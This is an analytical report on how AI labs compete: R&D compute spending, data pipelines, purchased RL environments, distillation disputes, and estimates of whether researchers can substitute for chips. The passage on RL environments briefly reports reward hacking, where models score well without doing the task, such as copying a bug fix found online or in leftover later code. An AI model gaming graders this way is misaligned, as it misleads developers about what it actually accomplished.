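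Larger groups have to stop people from undoing each other's improvements. Olmo 3 has 67 authors. For the middle stage of training, individual researchers tested their own data sources in short runs. The team then ran central tests of whole mixtures, which included checking how well the resulting model responded to post-training. Without the central tests, each researcher could report progress while the combined model got worse, because every token given to one source is taken from another.

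Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pre-train a model like Llama 3. A few years earlier, it organized an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, which took dozens of contributors a year. Hugging Face thinks teams improve mainly by training often, and recommends training a new model every two or three months. If that is right, know-how depends partly on compute, because a team needs chips to practise.

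### Most of the compute goes on finding out what works

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much OpenAI and two Chinese companies spent on the final training runs of released models. It uses the Chinese companies' stock-market filings and an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

| | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
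|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the number of operations in each final run, divided it by the useful work a chip does in an hour, and multiplied the result by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3. All these inputs are uncertain. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of its final-run spending. Leaving out the Hailuo models would reduce the share to about 12%.

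The rest of the money went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. A competitor who already knew what worked could skip some of this. If final runs take a share *f* of the original spending, and the competitor can avoid a share *s* of everything else, the competitor's cost as a fraction of the original is

*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*).

With *f* at 10%, a competitor who knew enough to skip all the other work would pay 10% of the original cost. One who could skip 90% of it would pay 19%, and one who could skip half would pay 55%. The tenfold saving is an upper limit, because a competitor may still have to generate synthetic data, and some of OpenAI's research was for later models.

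If companies behind the frontier save this way, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai hardly does, and they consider three companies too few to settle the question. SmolLM3 supports the prediction, since its main run took 63% of pre-training compute (276,480 chip-hours, compared with 161,280 for ablations and debugging). Hugging Face had less to discover because it started from a proven design and an earlier recipe of its own. But Olmo 3's builders also had a predecessor to work from, and the great majority of their compute still went to development.

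### Knowing that something is possible

Competitors can learn part of what worked from a finished model, even if its developer publishes nothing. Suppose a lab has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and each costs $50 million to test. The lab would need 5.5 tests on average, or $275 million, if it tested them in random order. A competitor that learned which idea worked would spend $50 million. It would still have to find the right settings and fix whatever went wrong.

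A capable team can get far with only an outline of a system's design. Epoch AI notes that a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. They knew that it worked and roughly how it was designed, but not the exact architecture, training objectives or training techniques. DeepMind published those details in July 2021, on the same day that the academics published their own system, RoseTTAFold. On a standard measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. The missing details probably account for part of that gap, but RoseTTAFold also used about half as much compute.

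Companies copied reasoning models even faster. These models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024, and several labs followed within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. Epoch AI compares this with the four-minute mile, where one runner's success persuaded others to try. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the secret lasted longer than these intervals suggest. Some other labs may also have been working on the idea already.

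Repeating one's own work is easier still. In a company podcast in April 2025, OpenAI staff guessed that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4, given what the company had since learned and built. That team would inherit software, data and routines that hundreds of colleagues had produced, so the guess is not evidence that ten outsiders could do the same.

Outsiders mostly learn a lab's ideas first. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, an interview by Schneider and Hauser (2024), the podcaster Shawn Wang said that research secrets spread at San Francisco parties and through people who leave. California lets employees join a competitor, and although they may not take intellectual property, they keep what they have learned. Wang's podcast had broadcast leaked details of GPT-4's mixture-of-experts design. Yet he said that no open model at the time of the interview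 came close to GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022. A lack of chips explains part of that delay.

The interviewer asked whether a government that stole GPT-4's weights and read OpenAI's emails for several months would have all it needed. Wang thought it would not, because much of the expertise lay in running very large clusters and was probably specific to the data centres that Microsoft had built for OpenAI. His co-host, Alessio Fanelli, added that the government would get a model trained two years earlier and would fall behind again. Both were judging from outside OpenAI, but Hugging Face's troubles with storage and data loading make their view plausible. Those problems arose from one team's particular machines and software, and stolen weights would not show how the team solved them.

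### Google DeepMind's attempt to keep knowledge in

Google DeepMind has tried to slow this spread by publishing less. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that the lab had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. Researchers found it harder to publish commercially valuable techniques or work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

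A six-month embargo on papers is useful when competitors can copy a major advance within months. It best protects details that they could not easily work out for themselves. It cannot hide that a released product works, or stop researchers from sharing details in conversation or taking them to a new employer.

DeepMind's publication rules may also have made hiring harder. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, counted research and advanced engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. DeepMind made 49% of them in 2022–23 and 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for scientists, who use papers to show other employers and universities what they can do.

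The timing fits, but Zeki's figures cannot separate the effect of the embargo from other pressures in those years. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster from a smaller base, which would have reduced DeepMind's share of hiring in any case. Current and former employees told Nolan that competitors' cash offers and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public had drawn people away. One former engineer complained of joining a research lab and then being asked to build products.

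## Are data pipelines a scarce input of their own?

Data is a scarce input of its own only if a lab with enough chips and good researchers can still run short of it. Labs disclose as little about their data as about their methods, but much of the raw material is free. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and several groups have published cleaned-up versions of it.

### From web pages to a training set

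A web archive is full of navigation menus, advertisements, spam and copies of the same text. A lab's software extracts the readable text, and a classifier then scores each page so the lab can discard the worst. Researchers often compare their filters with DCLM, a dataset from the 2024 project DataComp-LM. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) explain in *open-sci-ref-0.02* that the project gave everyone the same pool of Common Crawl pages and fixed the training and testing procedures, so only the choice of text could change the result.

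A filter can be too narrow. FineWeb-Edu, another public dataset, keeps only pages that look educational. *CuraWeb* (2026) tested a model trained on FineWeb-Edu and found that it did well on textbook-style science questions but scored 28% on MMLU, a broad exam on which guessing gives 25%.

Removing duplicates keeps a model from rereading the same passages, but it also shrinks the dataset. A lab that filters hard may run out of fresh text and have to repeat what is left. *CuraWeb* therefore selects for variety as well as quality. Its dataset beat DCLM by 1.82 points after 200 billion tokens of training and by 1.95 after a trillion. *FLUX* (2026) focuses on discarding less text. It kept 365 billion tokens from two crawls after removing duplicates, while DCLM's method kept 302 billion, and a small model trained on the FLUX data scored 1.4 points higher.

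The lab then decides how much of each kind of text to use. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) took its proportions (70% web text, 20% computer code and 10% mathematics) from Hugging Face's playbook and replaced only the web text with its own selection. Each test run used eight chips for about two days. Small tests of a mixture can mislead, as the K2 team discovered. Nezhurina and colleagues saw the same with MixtureVitae, a dataset with a lot of mathematics, code and reasoning. It ranked near the bottom of nine datasets when used to train a model of 130 million parameters, but roughly level with FineWeb-Edu for a model of 1.7 billion.

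Developers can also generate text. To make its Nemotron-CC dataset, Nvidia filtered web pages and had a language model rewrite some of them. According to Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models learn facts much more efficiently from rephrased text. Rewriting lets a lab turn compute into data, but it doesn't supply everything models need to learn. Allen-Zhu gave models a few sentences stating three people's birth years and saying that three other people were born in the same year as one of them. He then asked a question that required combining two of these facts. After training on a trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, no model reliably beat guessing, so Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of such reasoning early in pre-training.

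### Changing only the data

Nezhurina and colleagues extended DataComp-LM's approach by comparing finished datasets from different groups. For each of three datasets, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, keeping everything else fixed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Training data | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Average of the other nine |
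|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 67 | 52 | 60 | 69 |
| DCLM | 64 | 40 | 47 | 68 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 60 | 32 | 23 | 67 |

Training on a trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu instead of 300 billion more than tripled the compute and raised the average score across eleven tests from 57% to 60%. Switching to Nemotron-CC-HQ raised it by another seven points with no extra training compute, but most of that gain came from MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Nezhurina and colleagues suggest that models do better on both tests if they have seen text written as instructions and questions, which Nemotron-CC-HQ contains a lot of. On the other nine tests, switching datasets added two points, while the extra training added three.

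Data also matters in larger models. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia's experiments with 8-billion-parameter models, in which the model trained on Nemotron-CC scored 3 points higher than the one trained on DCLM and 7 points higher than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. Allen-Zhu then trained an ordinary model of the same size on the same data with the same budget. It scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's, which Allen-Zhu attributes to careful tuning. If so, a skilled engineer's tuning improved the score nearly as much as switching from DCLM to Nemotron-CC.

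### How much past progress came from data?

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an attempt to separate better data from better algorithms. The experimenters combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They expressed each improvement as a compute multiplier:

multiplier = compute needed with the old version / compute needed with the new version,

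where both versions reach the same test score. The 2025 dataset had a multiplier of 12.0 over the 2019 one, while the 2025 model design had a multiplier of only 3.7.

These figures give only a rough split. If the two gains were independent, together they would multiply efficiency by about 44. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so the gains must overlap. The models were also tiny, and K2-Horizon's largest model used about 200,000 times as much compute. Dwarkesh Podcast acknowledges that poor text may do less harm to a large model, which has spare capacity. Many improvements in model design also serve mainly to keep large runs stable and affordable, and a small experiment cannot measure those benefits.

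This result can be reconciled with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) if one new architecture made an enormous difference and better data has contributed more than most later refinements. The paper attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from older LSTM networks to the Transformer, the design on which nearly all current language models are based. The Dwarkesh experiment missed that switch because it began with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. The 2025 paper, in turn, largely ignores better data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, and it extrapolates from small runs to ones about 100,000 times larger.

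Neither study covers post-training, where labs now buy much of their data.

### Experts, practice tasks and graders

Web pages seldom record how a lawyer works through a contract or an accountant tracks down an error. Labs pay specialists to write examples of such work and to judge models' answers. They also build or buy reinforcement learning environments. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers about how these work. One environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with a task such as making a table of revenue by region. A grader, usually another program, compares the model's table with a reference solution. In a programming environment, the task might be to fix a bug, and the grader runs tests on the repaired code.

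The tasks have to be hard but not too hard. The model learns by comparing successful attempts with failures, so it learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. If it succeeds with probability *p* and makes *n* independent attempts, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is

1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 73%. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is 6%, and nearly all the compute is wasted. Several people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%. One suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. A lab therefore needs a continuing supply of harder tasks as its model improves.

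Their biggest worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug may find the answer online or in a later version of the code that the builders forgot to remove. Ordinary tests also give a clumsy repair that happens to pass the same score as a well-designed one. Builders usually need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes, even though newer models cheat less.

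One founder said that finding experts is the easier part, but "managing them and doing quality control is hard". A researcher said it is difficult to keep contractors motivated and make sure they don't hand the work to a language model. So an environment company depends on organizational know-how much as a lab does.

### What the market charges

Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Item | Typical price |
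|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

OpenAI bought hundreds of the website copies to train its ChatGPT agent, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. At $20,000 each, 300 of them would cost $6 million, and a lab can reuse them for later models. Labs spend more on tasks. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare that with the roughly $19 billion they expected OpenAI to spend on research compute in 2026.

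Cheap tasks can be a false economy. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates how much compute a lab spends on each task. If the model makes 64 attempts that use 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, one training run costs

64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480 per task.

Using the task in five runs takes $2,400 of compute, so a faulty $200 task could waste twelve times its price. Mechanize concludes that data and compute are complements, and that labs should spend heavily on both. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if labs believe this. A lab using its own chips may also pay less than $15 per million tokens, but the basic argument holds even at half that price.

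The main suppliers include Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake, Turing and Mercor. Surge's revenue had passed $1 billion by August 2025. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists. Its chief executive announced a $750 million investment at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to a Chinese account of reporting by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*).

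Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. Much of what labs spend on data is therefore pay for skilled people, although it doesn't appear in the labs' own staff costs. Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, far below Nvidia's 75% in its 2025 financial year. If Mercor were as hard to replace as Nvidia, it could probably charge much more than its experts cost.

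### When suppliers leak

A supplier that works for several labs learns which skills each is trying to improve. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported concerns that Meta could learn about the work of rivals that were Scale's customers. Google provided $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024, according to Verdict. *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (Ada Derana, 2025) reported that Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025, but that five people told Reuters it now intended to leave.

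OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence that labs feared a leak. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company had started to wind down its work with Scale before the deal because it needed more specialized data. These reports also don't show that Meta obtained a competitor's secrets.

Scale cut jobs in July, and Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) describes a widespread sense of turmoil. Yet Scale AI's *Scale's next era* (2026) reports that 2025 was the company's best year for revenue, partly because of its newer applications business. Google began talks with Scale's competitors within days of the deal, and OpenAI was already relying more on Mercor. Losing a large supplier evidently inconvenienced these labs but didn't leave them without data.

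Mercor then suffered a breach itself in March 2026, when hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source software library. The attack may have exposed labs' training methods as well as personal data, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigating. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still Mercor customers in July, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026).

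### Learning from a stronger model

A lab can avoid much of this work by training on a stronger model's answers, which people now call distillation. Strictly speaking, distillation uses the probabilities that the stronger model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token, but outsiders usually get only the finished text.

DeepSeek tried it with its own reasoning model, R1, training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI gives the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

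| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's outputs | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's outputs | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's outputs | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

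The smallest model scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 47% as high on GPQA, where guessing gets 25% of the questions right. The choice of test can therefore make a distilled model look much closer to its teacher than it is. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled, often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI assumes at least 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each, a length guessed by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. That gives 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models. At Mechanize's price of $15 per million tokens, they would cost $1.5 million, about 1% of what MiniMax spent on research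 and development compute in a year.

The dispute has since reached governments. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. An unnamed American official said distillation was Washington's main explanation for why Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

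Outsiders have trouble settling such arguments. For example, Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

A lab with billions of Claude's answers would still need its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, drawing on Lambert, argues that a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well across many environments. The company whose model is being distilled can also keep its best models private. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier prefer training on demonstrations, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Distillation gives these labs more demonstrations but not the software, environments and graders they lack.

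### What a lab can buy, copy or only build

Filtering methods and mixtures are the easiest parts of a data pipeline to copy. Public datasets keep improving, and *Edu-QuRating* reused Hugging Face's recipe although its researchers had not worked there. AI can now do some of the design. In *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), an automated system designed the rules for cleaning web text, and the resulting dataset beat DCLM by 1.71 points in otherwise identical runs. A lab still needs compute to check that a recipe works for a larger model.

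Vendors sell environments and experts' time, often to several labs at once. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A lab can pay for exclusive rights to keep a purchase from its rivals, but this would raise the price of a $1,000 task to $4,000 or $5,000. Data bought without exclusive rights can help a lab match its rivals but is unlikely to give it a lasting lead.

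A lab has to decide for itself what its model should practise and whether a grader rewards the right thing. The people best at this are not always AI researchers. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, might understand the limits of current models better than a researcher does. Labs have been moving more of this work in-house to save money, keep their priorities secret and use their own expertise. The scarce inputs in this part of the pipeline are skilled people and organizational know-how rather than raw data.

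Data from users comes closest to being a scarce input of its own. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can turn its customers' work into training tasks, while a new lab with the same chips and equally good researchers has no customers to learn from. Partnerships can fill some of the gap. Anthropic works with Benchling on biology software, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. But companies that own such products can refuse. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its website and sued Perplexity over an agent that shops on users' behalf.

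## Can better researchers make up for fewer chips?

A lab that can't get more chips can try to hire more or better researchers and choose its experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how much this can make up for the missing chips in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They mainly wanted to know whether a lack of compute would hold back AI systems that do AI research, but their data are about human staff.

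### A formula for research effort

Whitfill and Wu assume that a lab's algorithms improve at the rate

*θ* × *A*<sup>*φ*</sup> × *F*<sup>*λ*</sup>,

where *A* is the lab's algorithmic efficiency (how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute) and *F* is its research effort. *θ* is a constant for general productivity. *φ* determines whether further improvements get easier or harder to find as the algorithms get better. *λ* is at most 1 and allows for the effort people waste when many of them work in parallel.

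Research effort combines research compute *K* with labour *L*:

*F* = [*γK*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1 − *γ*)*L*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>]<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

The weight on compute, *γ*, is a number between 0 and 1, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. If *σ* is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a lab with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. If *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *K*<sup>*γ*</sup> × *L*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>, the form of Greenblatt's formula that Tadepalli uses. In the invented Labs A and B, *σ* is zero because every experiment needs one researcher and 100 chips.

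### Two estimates that conflict

Nobody can observe *σ* directly, so Whitfill and Wu infer it from what labs buy. When pay rises relative to the price of compute, a lab that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee. The more easily compute can replace people, the stronger this response should be:

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant,

where *H* is the number of staff, *w* is average pay and *r* is the price of compute. If *σ* were 2, doubling pay relative to the price of compute would quadruple compute per employee.

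The data cover 27 firm-years (one company in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 11 of them from DeepMind. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early nonprofit filings show what those labs paid, but for the other years and companies Whitfill and Wu relied on job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They took the price of compute from chip rental rates and had to guess which chips each lab used.

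These data give an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the input is not raw compute but the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so as frontier models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too. The number of experiments is

*E* = *x* × research compute / training compute,

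where training compute is what the lab spends on final training runs. The factor *x* measures how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the final one, *x* is 1,000.

With *E* in place of *K*, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So researchers can replace compute fairly easily in the raw-compute version, but not at all in the experiments version.

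### What a tenfold cut in compute would require

Suppose a lab starts with one unit of research compute, one unit of labour and equal weights (*γ* = 0.5), so that *F* = 1. It then loses nine tenths of its compute. At an elasticity of 2.58, the exponent (*σ* − 1)/*σ* is 0.612, and the labour that would bring *F* back to 1 has to satisfy

0.5 × 0.1<sup>0.612</sup> + 0.5 × *L*<sup>0.612</sup> = 1.

Since 0.1<sup>0.612</sup> is 0.244, *L*<sup>0.612</sup> must be 1.756, which makes *L* about 2.5. The same calculation for other elasticities gives these results:

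| Elasticity | Research effort with the same staff | Labour needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times |
| 1.49 | 39% | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times |
| 0.89 | 29% | 24 times |
| 0.5 | 18% | Impossible |
| 0 | 10% | Impossible |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the compute term alone is 0.5/0.1 = 5. For research effort to return to its old level, the compute and labour terms would have to add up to 1, which is impossible because the labour term can't be negative. Even unlimited labour would bring research effort back to only 20% of its old level.

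The amount of labour needed also depends on the weights. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of 1 but gives slightly more weight to labour than to compute, so the lab would need 10<sup>0.45/0.55</sup>, or 6.6 times as much labour instead of 10 times.

Whitfill and Wu say that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but the results for the raw-compute version varied more than this suggests. In one check, using only data from 2020 onwards lowers its estimated elasticity to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be 1 or less. In another, calculating the price of compute differently lowers the estimate to 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements. That change alone raises the labour needed from 2.5 times to 24 times.

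The formula also treats all labour as identical, so one researcher who achieves as much as 2.5 ordinary ones would count the same as 2.5 people. Restoring *F* only keeps the algorithms improving at their old pace. If the lab has also lost nine tenths of its training compute, it needs algorithms ten times as efficient to produce an equally capable model.

### Why the estimates differ

A hypothetical lab shows how the same history can support both answers. Over several years, its staff stays the same size, pay doubles and the price of compute falls by 90%. Its final training run becomes 1,000 times larger, and its research compute grows by the same factor.

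In terms of raw compute, people have become 20 times as expensive relative to compute, and the lab has responded by using 1,000 times as much compute per person. The implied elasticity is

ln 1,000 / ln 20 = 2.3.

Each near-frontier experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much as before, or 50 times as much relative to pay. The lab still runs the same number of experiments per person, which implies an elasticity of zero when measured in experiments.

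Labs' actual history resembles this. Whitfill and Wu found that the price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. They don't choose between the two versions of the calculation. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, and the result changed completely.

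The experiments version also depends on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how labs divide their compute, a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every lab in every year. *E* is then always *x*/3, so the data can't show whether labs ran more or fewer experiments. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why this version seems to fit so well, accounting for 98% of the variation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

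The ratio looks wrong. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which would mean OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on other work as on final runs. The multiple is about seven for Z.ai and three for MiniMax. The Information may have counted large experimental runs as training, which would explain part of the difference.

A wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate if it is constant, because the method compares changes. Suppose instead that the invented lab's research compute fell from nine times its training compute to the same amount as its training compute. It would then run a ninth as many experiments per person, and the elasticity for experiments would be ln 9 / ln 50, or 0.56, instead of zero. The raw-compute estimate would fall from 2.3 to 1.6. The ratio would have to fall 50-fold to bring the elasticity for experiments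 up to 1. So a moderate change in the ratio could change the conclusion from "people can't replace experiments" to "people can replace some of them", but only a very large one would make the two substitutes. Without figures for earlier years, it is impossible to tell whether the ratio changed by either amount.

Skill could also matter in a way that neither estimate captures. If a lab loses nine tenths of its research compute but its researchers learn to get the same information from runs a tenth the size, *x* rises tenfold and *E* doesn't change. The lab would lose nothing, even with an elasticity of zero. This takes judgement about which small results will hold at full size, and hiring more people doesn't supply it. The K2 team's misleading trials of data mixtures show that experienced people often get this wrong. Whitfill and Wu treat *x* as fixed, so their estimates concern the number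 of researchers, and we can infer little from them about this kind of skill.

A lab can also train smaller models. *E* depends on a lab's own training compute, so a lab that reduces both its final run and its research compute tenfold can run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Its algorithms would improve as quickly as the leader's, but it would still train its models with a tenth of the compute.

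### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek and Moonshot have tried to compete with American labs while export controls restrict the chips they can buy. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with excellent research taste. One example is multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Another is GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt at a task against other attempts at the same task, so it doesn't need a separate model to judge them.

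Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score and, where it can, estimates the model's training compute. Its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 142.2 |
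| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148.2 |

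DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with perhaps an eleventh of the compute, but almost six months later, when the best American models scored about 154. It scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which may have used more than 80 times as much compute. These scores are uncertain by several points in each direction, so it is safest to conclude only that each pair of models was in the same range.

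OpenAI had plenty of chips and talented researchers, but it trained gpt-oss-120b with about as much compute as the Chinese labs used for their models. Gpt-oss-120b scored about five points lower than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Its release a few months earlier may explain part of the gap, but Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released within two weeks of gpt-oss-120b, scored 145.8 with almost the same compute. OpenAI may have put its best people and ideas into GPT-5. Still, the comparison gives no sign that a leading American lab gets much more out of a given amount of training compute than its Chinese competitors do.

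The table shows only the compute used to train each finished model. The *K* in Whitfill and Wu's formula is research compute, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot publishes how much it uses. If Moonshot distilled Claude by training on its outputs, as Anthropic alleges, some of Anthropic's compute also contributed to Kimi's score without appearing in the table.

### A lag of months

Another way to judge these labs is by how long ago the leaders reached the same level. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes the score of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) and finds the first date a public closed model matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026. No open model had overtaken it by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release.

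Other measures give longer lags:

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI's overall score, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Private tests | 8–10 months |

The task-length figure comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and the cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The last two rows come from an older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests. Its results suggest that open models look better on tests whose questions are public, perhaps because developers tune their models to familiar tests or because the questions get into the training data. Raschka points out that closed labs may have reached these scores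 earlier with unreleased models.

Even the longer lags are short compared with the difference in compute. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, OpenAI had a tenth of its current compute about 20 months earlier:

ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.66 years.

If compute were all that mattered, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 20 months behind, but it would also benefit from what the field had learned in those months. Less than three years after the original GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher with a fifth of the training compute. The short lag shows that Chinese labs have kept up with algorithmic progress, but not how much of that progress they made themselves.

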